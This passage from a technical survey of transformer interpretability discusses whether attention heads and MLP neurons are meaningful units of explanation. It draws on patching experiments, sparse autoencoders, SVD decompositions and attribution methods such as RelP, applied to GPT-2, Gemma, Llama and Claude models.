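UNPACK also recovered the known connections between heads. When Chen and colleagues traced back from the name movers' queries, S-inhibition heads were among the top hundred contributors every time, and usually ranked first among earlier heads. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that S-inhibition heads steer those queries. But Chen and colleagues had to look specifically at the query path to see this. In the overall ranking, MLPs and early heads get a lot of credit simply because so many paths pass through them. The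 method also divides credit equally among keys, queries and values, a split that the analyst chooses rather than measures in the model.

### Patching queries, keys and values separately

UNPACK describes an ordinary run without changing it. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, instead patched the queries, keys and values of an attention layer separately. They trained small two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last letter of a five-letter string. Four solved examples in the prompt showed which rule applied. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training, while others started with mostly the copy-last task and gradually moved to an equal mix.

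Bruijns and colleagues corrupted the prompts by changing the answers in the examples to follow the other rule. They then restored parts of the second layer from the clean run. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy this recovered, averaged over the models that had learned both tasks.

| Restored in layer 2 | Unequal training, copy first | Unequal training, copy last | Equal training, copy first | Equal training, copy last |
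|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keys | 81% | 39% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Values | 20% | 19% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the MLP | 55% | 89% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Restoring queries, keys and values together also brought back 100% in every column, so a researcher who patched all three together would have seen no difference between the two kinds of training. Patching them separately shows that the equally trained models rely on keys alone, while the others need both keys and values for a full recovery. For copying the last letter, restoring keys alone brought back 39% and values alone 19%, while restoring both brought back 100%.

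The unequally trained models mostly don't use attention in the second layer to copy the last letter, although the 100% makes it look as if they do. When Bruijns and colleagues replaced that layer's attention output with its average, the models still copied the last letter with 99.1% accuracy, while accuracy on the first letter fell to 2.1%. Attention in the first layer has already written the last letter into the residual stream, and the MLP in the second layer reads it from there.

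The patching result is still correct. It shows that second-layer attention can produce the right answer when it gets the right keys and values, even though the rest of the corrupted run favours the wrong one. In an ordinary run the model already has the answer by another route, so this ability makes little difference. Bruijns and colleagues describe the layer as sufficient for the task but not necessary.

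Good performance after an ablation doesn't prove that the ablated component was unused either, since a backup may have taken over. Bruijns and colleagues therefore also measured direct effects on the correct logit in the unmodified run. In the unequally trained models, the second layer's MLP contributed most to copying the last letter and that layer's attention contributed most to copying the first, so a backup is unlikely to explain the 99.1%. The 89% recovery from restoring the MLP's input would have been weaker evidence by itself, because that input already includes the output of the second layer's attention.

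## Is an attention head one unit or several?

Wang and colleagues named the heads of the IOI circuit after what they do on IOI prompts. Head 9.9 is called a name mover because it copies names in sentences like the one about Mary and John, but such sentences are a tiny share of the text a language model processes. On other text, the head might do something unrelated. It might also do several things at once on a single prompt, since its queries, keys and values are 64-dimensional vectors and one task may use only a few directions in those spaces.

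### Heads with unrelated jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on general text. For each layer, they joined the weighted sums of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and trained an SAE on it. Each feature direction $d_i$ then has a slice of 64 coordinates for every head, and the length of the slice shows how strongly that head writes the feature. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

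$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a feature has a slice of length 0.96 in one head, 0.28 in another and zero in the rest, the first head's share is 77%. An SAE trained on the attention output couldn't provide these shares as directly, because at that point the output matrix has mixed all the heads into the same 768 coordinates.

Kissane and colleagues read the ten features with the largest share for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they do at least two different things. The estimate is rough, since people judged which features were related and an SAE can learn misleading features. They also tested one head, 10.2, without relying on the SAE. Its features suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses. On synthetic prompts for each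 task, ablating 10.2 affected the model's predictions more than ablating any other head in its layer. This is good evidence that 10.2 does both tasks, but it covers only one of the roughly 130 heads estimated to be polysemantic.

HeadVis, a tool Luger and colleagues built for browsing attention heads, revealed a clearer case in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had found that this head helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. On a broad range of text, the head also attends from "776" to "1", the two tokens that make up 1776, and between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

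These could still be a single behaviour if the head represented the three kinds of token similarly. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each separated into three clusters. PCA can mislead, because the directions with the most variation don't necessarily affect the attention score, but the clusters matched the behaviours visible in the tokens. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't done it.

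QK attribution on single examples matched a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending of a year, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, and nobody has explained the cutoff. An attribution explains one score at a time, so it can easily miss a cutoff that appears only when the input varies.

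An attention head can do unrelated jobs without making its output ambiguous to later layers. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. This is a form of superposition, in which several features share the same units. A head can write in up to 64 independent directions, so, as Luger and colleagues point out, it can use different directions for different jobs without help from other heads. They don't know whether the line-width head does this.

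### Splitting a head's weights into directions

The SAE and PCA both start from activations. The singular value decomposition (SVD) behind ACC++ starts from the weights instead. Ignoring bias terms, it makes the attention score a sum of 64 contributions, one for each pair of directions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_{k=1}^{64} (\hat{x}_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot \hat{x}_j)$$

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few of these contributions usually account for the whole score. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts and examined cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token, excluding attention to the first token. To separate signal from noise, they discarded the largest set of contributions that added up to zero or less. Suppose a head had only six directions, contributing 9, 6, 4, 1, −2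 and −3. The last four add up to zero, so the rule keeps 9 and 6, which add up to the full score of 15. The rule can discard a fairly large contribution, such as the 4 here, if others cancel it.

Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 directions remained, and often only two or three. The number differed between heads in a way that fits their roles.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Directions behind its attention |
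|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous token head | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | About six |
| 9.9 | Name mover | A larger set, some of which recur often |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token head | Many |

Head 4.11 only has to detect that two tokens are adjacent, while head 3.0 has to check whether two tokens are identical, which probably requires comparing them in most directions. The scores were also sparse on text unrelated to indirect object identification (IOI).

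Earlier heads appear to send signals through these same directions. Franco and Crovella took an earlier head's output and removed only the part that lay in the directions a later head was using. This barely changed the residual stream, whose cosine similarity before and after the removal was generally above 0.999. Yet for almost every connection they tested, removing the signal lowered the logit difference and adding more raised it. *Talking Heads* (2024) found similar channels, one or two dimensions wide, into the queries and values of later heads, but found none in the one case it tested for keys.

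On a given input, a small part of a head often accounts for most of its effect. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head as a set of channels. Each channel carries information when two tokens match a pair of QK directions and the information matches a direction in the OV circuit. This leaves the rest of the head available for other functions, but doesn't show that the model uses it for any.

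### How few directions a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, measured how many directions GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They applied SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head and to both matrices of every MLP, with the bias terms included. They then gave each direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\widetilde{W} = \sum_k m_k\, \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with a mask of 0.3 takes 30% of its input from the clean prompt and 70% from a corrupted one. In the QK matrices, the mask simply shrinks the direction. Ahmad and colleagues trained the masks, but not the model, to minimize

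$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model, $p$, and those of the masked model, $p_m$. The second term pushes the masks towards zero, with strength $\lambda$. A direction counted as removed if its final mask value was 0.01 or less.

The experiments included two tasks besides IOI. In one, the model must predict a gendered pronoun, as in "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he". In the other, called greater-than, it must complete a year in a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", where any two digits above 14 are correct. Exact match in the table is apparently how often the masked model's top answer was the same as the full model's.

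| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Gendered pronouns | 96.8% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | Not reported | Not reported | 33% |

The directions that survived on IOI were concentrated in heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, which supports both studies. If they had been spread evenly, each head's QK matrix would have kept five or six of its 64. Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of removing over 95% of directions as minimal, which is fair for the pronoun task but less convincing for greater-than. An exact match of 33% could be harmless on greater-than, because a model that switches its answer from 28 to 35 is still right, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure.

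### What is inside name mover 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues then looked at what individual directions in the QK matrix of head 9.6 respond to. They numbered the directions from strongest to weakest and described three in detail.

| Direction | Mask | Reported role | Typical contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Detects the first token of the prompt | 20 to 25 times as large there as elsewhere |
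| 7 | 0.64 | Separates names from actions | +3.5 for names, −4.4 for words like "gave" |
| 28 | 0.97 | Highlights names, often more at first mention | 5.2 for the first "Kevin", 2.1 for the second |

They conclude that the head carries out several independent computations. But softmax receives only the sum of the contributions, and directions 7 and 28 both raise the scores of names. The two directions could just as well be parts of a single job, finding a name to copy. The head would then be several units in a weaker sense than one that both copies digits and completes web addresses.

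The labels are also approximate. Direction 28 gives the word "and" a value between 2.9 and 3.9, which is higher than the value for the second "Kevin". Ahmad and colleagues say that one direction in name mover 10.0 favours the correct name, but it does so in only 54% to 59% of cases, slightly better than chance with two names to choose from.

Ahmad and colleagues have stronger evidence for directions in the OV matrices, because they changed these directions and measured how the model's answers changed. Several directions raise the logits of masculine or feminine pronouns. On prompts about men, they set all of these directions to their average strength on prompts about women, and they did the reverse on prompts about women. On the prompts about men, the average logit difference fell from 2.53 to −1.10, and 84% of the model's "he" answers became "she". On the prompts about women, it fell only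 from 2.84 to 1.01, and 5% of the "she" answers became "he". When they also made the directions five times as strong, all of these answers flipped in both cases, but a model might never reach such values by itself. The directions clearly influence the pronoun, although they don't fully control it at their normal strength.

The weights alone don't show which directions a head uses for a task, as one direction in head 11.7 illustrates. It raises the scores of feminine words, and its singular value of 22 is more than twice that of the other gender directions listed. But it is almost equally active on prompts about men and women, so it can't help the model choose between masculine and feminine words, and its mask fell nearly to zero. Masks trained on other text might well keep it. The small number of surviving directions therefore depends on the task as much as on the head. IOI prompts come from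 the same few templates, so a head needs very little of its capacity to handle them.

### Are singular directions the model's own units?

SVD always returns perpendicular directions, while a model's features may point in any direction. Suppose a head has two functions. It matches feature $a = (1, 0)$ in the query with $a$ in the key, and feature $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ with $b$. Its QK matrix is

$$a^\top a + b^\top b = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

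The singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and the singular directions are $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$. The stronger direction responds equally to $a$ and $b$, and the weaker one responds to them with opposite signs. Neither direction matches either of the head's two functions. A researcher could still find a plausible label for each direction, but removing either one would affect both functions.

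Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate functions, and that the relevant computation may be spread over weaker directions. PCA has the same problem because it also returns perpendicular directions. A head could also respond to more than 64 features, too many for each to have its own singular direction. Franco and Crovella suggest that training aligns singular directions with the features a head needs, but that each feature may correspond to a combination of several directions.

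The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids some of these restrictions. Like SVD, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, but the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The method trains the pieces so that few are necessary on any one input and removing any combination of the others leaves the output almost unchanged. To test this strictly, it searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

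When the researchers decomposed a four-layer language model, the pieces of its attention layers typically spanned several heads. If that holds for larger models, the real units may cross the boundaries between heads, so a head may be neither one unit nor a container for several. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, but said in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real large language model. The four-layer result doesn't settle the matter, because the model is small and a piece that spans several heads might still make sense in each head separately.

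*Weights Read and Write Features* also splits weights into learned components, and finds that heads can use part of another head's output. Three output components of S-inhibition head 8.6 contribute most to the queries of negative name mover 11.10, while another component of 8.6 isn't among the strongest contributors. A single edge between the two heads would not show this difference. But some of the components in heads 5.5 and 9.6 were still broader than the researchers wanted, with no separate parts for "John" and "Mary".

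### Before or after "and"

Looking inside heads has also changed the account of the IOI task. Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads record where the repeated name first appeared, but not how they represent that position. The heads could have encoded, for example, the name's position in the sentence or the distance between its two mentions.

Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 5 with its SAE features plus the reconstruction error, which together equal the original. They then set one feature at a time to zero, which clearly lowered the average logit difference for three features. All three respond to repeated names, but they differ in whether the name's first mention came before or after "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" comes after "and"; it would come before if the sentence began "When John and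 Mary".

All three features come mainly from head 5.5, whose attention would look like ordinary induction in either sentence. An induction head attends to the token after the first "John", which is "and" in "John and Mary". This may be how the information gets into the head's output.

To test the idea without the SAE, Kissane and colleagues patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". The replacements came from prompts that kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" but used different names and added text at the start and between the name's two mentions. This patch kept 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of zeroing those outputs and 100% is the ordinary run. When the replacements came from prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside", the patch kept 43%.

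The model therefore seems to track which side of "and" a name was on, rather than its position or distance. The 43% result suggests that this isn't the whole signal, or that the features also respond partly to "alongside". The hypothesis came from the SAE, but the experiment that confirmed it patched whole layer outputs, which requires only fairly coarse access. Researchers had no reason to try those prompts before they had the hypothesis.

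The SAEs couldn't trace the rest of the circuit. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 7 and 8 with their SAE reconstructions noticeably lowered the logit difference, so the SAEs lost information that the S-inhibition heads write. The result does agree with Franco and colleagues, who found that name mover 9.9 receives different signals depending on which name comes first. They also traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits shared many components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

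The SAEs also revealed a difference between two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, that had seemed redundant. The features of 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match than 5.5 does. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1 gave the expected token less than 0.3 of its attention when one preceding token matched and over 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 already gave it 0.7 when only one matched. When Kissane and colleagues broke the longer matches in real text, head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

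### Many patterns but perhaps one function

A head can also appear to have more functions than it does. Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the newline after "dream". QK attribution shows that it matches an "ea" sound in the query with a newline that follows an "ee" sound in the key. Its OV circuit then copies the newline, as in ordinary induction. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, or words for relatives. These patterns look very different at the token level, but each head finds something similar to the current token and attends to what is relevant there.

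The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions is harder to classify. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also helped to label the sentiment of a text and to continue a dialogue between two speakers. PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters. The OV circuit always copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched a feature for being about to produce certain content with instances of that content that the model had marked as relevant.

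The features involved were different in each setting, so the head could be performing many functions with a similar structure. To find out, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. These features represented other kinds of relevant content and had been almost perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. The head therefore treats several kinds of content as similar, though the rest of the model keeps them apart. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

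The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one function, but they aren't convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the function precise enough to test on others. The description "copies whatever the model has marked as relevant" is so broad that a counterexample would be hard to find.

Counting features also doesn't settle whether a head is one unit or several. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features such as "'board' is next by induction", each for a different token. Describing a head that copies any token would take many such features, although the head does only one thing. Luger and colleagues make the same criticism of several methods that describe an attention layer's output with single directions.

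Competition between tokens could have a similar effect. Suppose a head gives names a score of 10 and places a score of 5. It would give a name 99.3% of its attention when one name and one place are present, and attend to the place when there is no name. The head would seem to have two functions if it were tested on two different sets of prompts, but it would be following a single rule that ranks names above places. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads work this way, because they have so far studied one query and one key at a time.

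### Same-set suppression

Luger and colleagues' last case is a head that mostly attends between places, people and teams. In a list of European countries that also included Zambia, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia". To test this, they wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five cities are in a certain country when one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

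They then compared the head's query for each country with its key for each city, after subtracting the average query and the average key. The table shows the average cosine similarities.

| Vectors compared | Country and its own cities | Country and other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | +0.17 | Not reported |
| Head's queries and keys | −0.47 | +0.01 |

The residual stream represents a country and its cities as somewhat similar, and the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign of that similarity. In a simple version, each country has one coordinate, which is 1 for the country and its cities and 0 for everything else. The query matrix multiplies these coordinates by 3 and the key matrix multiplies them by −1, so "Spain" gives "Madrid" a score of −3 and "Paris" a score of 0. In a list of four Spanish cities and Paris, softmax then gives Paris 83% of the attention, although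 Paris and "Spain" have no nonzero coordinate in common.

A researcher who reads only the attention layer's input and output can't see this reversal. The input suggests the opposite, because it represents Spain and Madrid as similar. The output contains information copied from Paris, mixed with the outputs of the other heads, but not the comparison that selected Paris. The attention pattern would show that the head attended most to Paris, but not that it had given the Spanish cities lower scores because they matched the country. Recomputing the queries and keys from the layer's input would show the reason.

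The behaviour is much less clear-cut on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places, and others involve places from a single region with none that stands out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a", so this too was a mismatch between countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

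With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This is well above the figure for Zambia, as same-set suppression predicts, but far below 0.87, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must also have attracted the head. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what this head does with places. Because the 185 sentences differed only in their countries and cities, the suppression was easy to find, but the head looked simpler than it is.

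## Are single neurons a useful unit of explanation?

An MLP's hidden layer already consists of separate neurons, so researchers can split it up without SVD or an additional trained network. Yet many circuit studies have used SAE features instead, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Experiments seemed to support this choice, as circuits built from neurons needed far more units than circuits built from features. But in some of these experiments, the "neurons" were coordinates of the vectors that modules write to the residual stream, not the MLP's hidden neurons. Measuring one matrix multiplication earlier, before the down-projection, changed the result a great deal.

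### The case for learned features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of unit on subject-verb agreement in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". They paired each prompt with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural. They then estimated the effect of swapping each unit's value between the two prompts, kept the units with the largest effects, and set the rest to their average values.

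In Pythia-70M, 100 feature nodes preserved most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 500 feature nodes and about 50,000 neurons. Human raters also found the Pythia features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The paper's first version, from 2024, covered only Pythia-70M, so the Gemma result showed that the gap wasn't limited to one tiny model.

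These counts somewhat favour the features. An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, and Marks and colleagues counted each leftover error as one node, although it is a whole vector. They acknowledged that this makes the comparison unfair and also tested circuits without the error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

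Marks and colleagues also used the features to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and it learned to rely on gender. In the Gemma version, they inspected the 46 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 43 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 67.7% to 76.0%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 81.9% to 51.5%, close to chance. Retraining the last step of the classifier then raised accuracy on profession to 95.0%.

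They couldn't do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. They instead used the balanced data and its labels to pick the 43 neurons that contributed most to the reliance on gender. Ablating these left the agreement with gender at 84.3%.

According to a footnote, "neuron" here means any direction aligned with a single coordinate, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". The SAEs split up attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and the neurons were the coordinates of those same vectors. The comparison therefore didn't include the hidden neurons inside the MLPs.

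### What makes a coordinate meaningful

A vector's coordinates depend on the chosen set of axes, called a basis. A basis is privileged if the model's design gives its axes a special role, which makes features more likely to line up with them.

An MLP's hidden layer has a privileged basis because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron's input separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs $(1, -1)$, and the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The result is $(1, 0)$. If we turn the axes 45 degrees clockwise, the same input has the coordinates $(1.41, 0)$. ReLU leaves these unchanged, so the result is still $(1, -1)$ in the original axes. The result therefore depends on which axes ReLU is applied in, and the model applies it in the axes defined by its neurons.

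The down-projection then mixes the neurons. Suppose only the second of three neurons is active, with a value of 3, and its row in the output matrix is $(0.4, -0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$:

$$(0, 3, 0)\, W_{\text{out}} = 3 \times (0.4, -0.2, 0.5, 0.1) = (1.2, -0.6, 1.5, 0.3)$$

One active neuron has become four nonzero coordinates. If a later layer reads the output along the direction $(0.4, -0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$, it gets $0.48 + 0.12 + 0.75 + 0.03 = 1.38$. A researcher who keeps only the largest output coordinate preserves 0.75 of the 1.38, or 54%. Preserving all of it requires keeping either all four coordinates or the one neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron can affect all 4,096 coordinates of the output. Each coordinate also combines contributions from every active neuron, so keeping it for the sake of one neuron also keeps part of the other neurons' contributions.

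No nonlinear function acts on the output coordinates one by one. Apart from some details of normalisation, you could therefore rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing what the model computes. In theory, the coordinates should be no more meaningful than random directions. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they do stand out. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each parameter, and rules out normalisation and rounding as causes. Even so, the model's design gives little reason to expect each coordinate to have its own function.

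### Reading the MLP before the down-projection

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement experiment in Llama 3.1 8B and included the hidden neurons. They used the four sentence types from Marks and colleagues, with prompts such as "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers like". For each type, they ranked units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

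They measured faithfulness with everything outside the circuit set to its average. For completeness, they ablated only the circuit and measured the share of the behaviour that survived. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This measure of completeness differs from Wang and colleagues' test.

Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores, even though there were more neurons to choose from. At each token position, the model has 458,752 neurons and 131,072 MLP output coordinates. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

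Fewer neurons than output coordinates were enough because the neurons' attribution scores were more spread out and included more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total. High-scoring neurons also appeared throughout the model, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis causes these differences. The scores fit this explanation, but they don't show that the nonlinear function is responsible.

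The result held in several variations. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller and came close to SAE circuits, whether the SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The pattern was the same in Gemma 2 9B. MLP neurons also did better than output coordinates when the researchers ranked units without a counterpart prompt, and when they set ablated units to zero instead of their average.

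Marks and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, so a difference between models can't explain why neurons did so much better in the later study. But the earlier figure of 50,000 neurons isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because it included coordinates of attention outputs and the residual stream, while Arora and colleagues tested each kind of unit separately. When they ablated MLP neurons, the attention heads apparently kept running. Their neuron circuits therefore describe only what the MLPs contribute to agreement, much as the 26-head IOI circuit covered only attention heads and left the MLPs running.

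### Integrated Gradients and RelP

Both studies first ranked units with Integrated Gradients, the refinement of attribution that averages the gradient over several points. For a unit with value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its counterpart, the version they used is

$$\text{IG}(a) = (a - a') \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{i}{n}(a - a')}$$

where $L$ is the logit difference. Arora and colleagues used ten points, so each set of scores took ten backward passes, and the result was still an approximation.

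They then switched to a method called RelP, short for relevance patching. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a simpler one that gives the same result on the prompt in question. It treats the normalisation scale and the attention pattern as constants. Llama's MLPs use the function $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ constant. The score is then

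$$\text{RelP}(a) = (a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial L_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a}$$

which takes only one backward pass.

Gated MLPs require a further correction because a neuron's value is the product of two factors that both depend on the input. Suppose the factors are $2x$ and $3x$, so the neuron's value is $6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the value is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the gradient by the input attributes 12 to $x$, twice the neuron's value. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product, which gives 6. Integrated Gradients with ten points between 0 and 1 would give 6.6.

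Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *RelP* at the same time as Arora and colleagues, who adopted the name RelP from them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with the results of actual patching on IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for ordinary attribution and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the scores across each output vector, so this result applies to whole MLPs, not single neurons.

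RelP isn't always better than simpler methods. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, where a lower score means the circuits match the model's behaviour more closely. For Llama 3.1 8B, RelP and a version of ordinary attribution both averaged 0.08 across five tasks, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

RelP clearly improved results on subject-verb agreement, where about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately.

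| Units | Ranked by Integrated Gradients | Ranked by RelP |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output coordinates | Largest circuits of the three | More faithful than with Integrated Gradients |
| MLP neurons | About 100 times smaller than with output coordinates | Nearly perfect with about 200 neurons |
| SAE features of the MLP output | Smallest circuits of the three | Slightly better than with Integrated Gradients |

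The factor of 100 comes entirely from the choice of units, because the attribution method was the same for both. RelP then closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features.

RelP holds attention patterns constant, as do the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, so it misses neurons that affect only where a later head attends. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits in the original model, where attention patterns can change, so the high scores suggest that RelP missed few important neurons on this task. It could miss more on a task that depends on finding the right token.

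The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is far more than a person could read.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had studied the same kind of question in 2025 with transcoder features.

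Arora and colleagues kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the model's five most likely answers. They excluded 12 neurons that are active on almost any text, which left 257. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in an earlier project. These 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

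To test the groups, they multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

This is good evidence that small groups of neurons can control separate steps of the answer, but weaker evidence that the six groups describe the whole computation. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 may do things that don't fit this explanation. They also chose the intervention strength separately for each group, and an activation at −4 times its usual value might never occur in an ordinary run.

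A second test used milder changes and covered all 50 questions in the dataset. It varied the activation of just one neuron, the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution (neuron 8079 in layer 23), between zero and twice its normal value. This was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. The model must therefore have had the state available internally, although the question never named it.

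### Other meanings of "neuron"

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark mentioned above, also compared neurons with SAE features. In this part of the benchmark, a researcher proposes a variable that the model might compute and looks for the part of an activation that carries it. One such variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the right answer is the third option in one question and the first in another. If part of the activation carries the position, copying that part from the second question into the first should make the model choose the first option instead of the third.

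The table shows how often such swaps had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers and sets of prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the answer | Answer letter | Carrying the one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the variable | 77% | 94% | 54% |
| Single coordinates | 66% | 86% | 47% |
| SAE features | 58% | 80% | 38% |
| The whole vector | 46% | 77% | 35% |

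Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. But they use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of any vector, and on these tasks the vector was the residual stream, so the result is not direct evidence about the MLP's hidden neurons. If anything, the result is less favorable to SAEs than it first appears, because they did worse than coordinates that should in theory be almost arbitrary.

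A good score on the benchmark also doesn't show that a few coordinates are enough, because the researchers trained a mask to select whichever coordinates or features worked best. The trained directions did best on all three variables, which suggests that the model doesn't store these variables along single coordinates. But those directions had an advantage because the researchers trained them on the variables themselves.

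Some software still uses "neuron" in this wider sense. In CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, an "MLP neuron" is by default one of the residual stream coordinates that the MLP reads and writes. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these per layer. A separate option selects the 14,336 hidden neurons in each layer, which Seth and colleagues acknowledge are what most researchers mean by the term. They chose the default because it requires fewer computing resources and treats attention and MLPs alike.

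CircuitKIT includes RelP, but its developers have so far validated RelP on only one task in GPT-2, and the default method is still a form of Integrated Gradients. CircuitKIT's defaults are therefore close to the two choices that Arora and colleagues changed. Someone who uses these defaults could easily get a very large circuit and wrongly conclude that the model's hidden neurons are a poor unit of explanation.

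### Neurons with several meanings

A circuit of 200 neurons explains little if nobody can say what the neurons do. Subject-verb agreement is also an unusually simple test, because the sentences come from templates and the model only has to choose between singular and plural.

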